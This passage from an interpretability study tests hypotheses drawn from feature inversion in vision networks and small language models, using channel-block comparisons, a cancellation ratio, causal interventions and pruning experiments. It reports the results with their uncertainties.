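In the November study, Shu uses inversion only to suggest hypotheses, then tests them with gradients and interventions. The main hypothesis, which came from the adjoint pictures, is that many channels respond to the background and the output weights partly cancel those responses.

To test whether the response is shared, Shu blended a faint texture into the backgrounds of 1,024 bird photographs without changing the birds, and split a layer's channels into four fixed blocks. For each block, Shu estimated the layer's response to the edit twice, once from the channels in the block and once from the channels outside it. Both estimates used the same 16 directions, which Shu had found on separate photographs.

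The two estimates agreed much better when they came from the same photograph than from different photographs with the same texture. The cosine similarity was higher by 0.555 to 0.595 in one ResNet-18 layer and by 0.874 to 0.884 in a ViT-B/16 layer. Separate blocks of channels therefore share information about the background edit. The 16 directions cover only 42% and 49% of the response in those layers, so the result doesn't mean that each block contains the whole background.

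The cancellation test used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Shu altered either the background or the animal in 444 photographs and added up the resulting changes to the chosen logit separately for channels with positive weights (P) and negative weights (N). The measure is

$$R = \frac{(P+N)^2}{P^2+N^2}$$

R is 0 if the two changes cancel, 1 if one of them is zero, and 2 if they have the same size and direction. For each photograph, Shu combined the results of four edits. The average R was 0.906 for backgrounds (95% interval 0.868 to 0.944) and 1.089 for animals (95% interval 1.054 to 1.125).

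The difference is in the predicted direction, but 0.906 is only a little below 1, and R was below 1 for 266 of the 444 backgrounds. The adjoint pictures had suggested a larger effect, though mainly in other networks. The cancellation they showed also predicted the measured R poorly for individual photographs. The rank correlation was 0.114 for animals and 0.088 for backgrounds, and the second could easily be zero.

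R also depends on the grouping. When Shu treated all 512 channels separately, the corresponding ratio for backgrounds was 9.263, so the individual contributions mostly reinforced one another. Opposition appears when one first sums the positive-weight channels and the negative-weight channels as two separate groups. In 248 photographs, these two groups opposed each other while the individual channels showed net reinforcement.

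A background's influence can grow even as cancellation gets stronger. After heavy blurring, R for backgrounds fell from 0.906 to 0.619, but the energy of the background's net effect on the logit rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559 because the separate contributions had grown. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 25.9%.

### Units that oppose an effect in one decision and promote it in another

If a group of units opposes the effect of a background edit, weakening the group's response to the edit should increase that effect. Shu tested this in ViT-B/16 with two groups of 384 units, each selected on separate photographs for opposing the effect in one comparison between bird species. The intervention reduced a group's response to the edit by 10% and did not change how the network processed the unedited picture. The table gives the average change in the size of the background's effect on 264 new photographs,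 in hundred-thousandths of a logit.

| Group weakened | American coot against brambling | Black swan against ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Weakening group A makes the background matter more for telling a coot from a brambling, but less for telling a swan from a grouse. Weakening group B does the reverse. Shu took both comparisons from the same run of the network, so the difference can't come from a change in the input or the weights. Labeling such a group "background suppression" therefore requires specifying which decision the label applies to.

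This is good causal evidence, because Shu fixed the groups before testing them on new photographs. But the effects are averages, and they are tiny, at most 0.0004 of a logit. For group A, only 97 of the 264 photographs showed both an increase in one comparison and a decrease in the other. The average pattern for group B is the reverse, and 115 photographs showed it.

Language models gave a similar result. Shu took a small vector that represents whether two named people share an attribute and added it to an internal state of Qwen2.5-1.5B under two phrasings of a question. The vector's average effect on the choice between "red" and "blue" was +0.00654 logits under one phrasing and −0.00176 under the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was positive under both. The phrasings also differed in length and word position, so the question's meaning may not be the only cause of the reversal in Qwen.

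### Comparing contained information with its effect

A pruning experiment in the same study shows how much the information in a channel can differ from its usefulness to the next layer. Shu removed a set of channels, adjusted the remaining weights to compensate, then restored the missing channels one at a time and measured how much closer the next layer's output came to the original. One prediction of this improvement used only how much of a channel's activity the remaining channels could not reproduce, while the other also used the next layer's weights on that channel.

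In one ResNet-50 layer, the first prediction had a rank correlation of 0.420 with the measured benefit, and the second had 0.997. A near-perfect correlation is expected for the second because it follows from an exact formula for a linear layer. The first prediction's low correlation is more informative, but its accuracy varies a lot between networks. In three layers of the transformer ViT-S/16, this prediction, which uses unique information alone, had correlations of 0.919 to 0.948 with the benefit.

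Shu also tested whether source-grounded inversion can predict which changes to a picture will raise or lower the network's preference for a class. For each of the 444 cat and dog photographs, the test ranked eight pixel edits by their effect. Gradients weighted by how pixels normally vary together had a rank correlation of 0.9936 with the true order, while the inversion had 0.0139, which is indistinguishable from chance. Gradients have an advantage because they give the effect of very small edits by definition, but a picture of what the classifier uses should still have done better than chance.

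The inversions were slightly more useful for choosing which channels to examine. On 1,020 bird photographs, Shu removed the component all channels shared, then used the inversions to select channels that seemed sensitive to particular regions. These channels responded more to edits in those regions than random channels of similar strength, and restoring them changed the network's preference slightly more, by 0.00199. The predicted and measured signed effects of the channel groups had an average correlation of only 0.0485.
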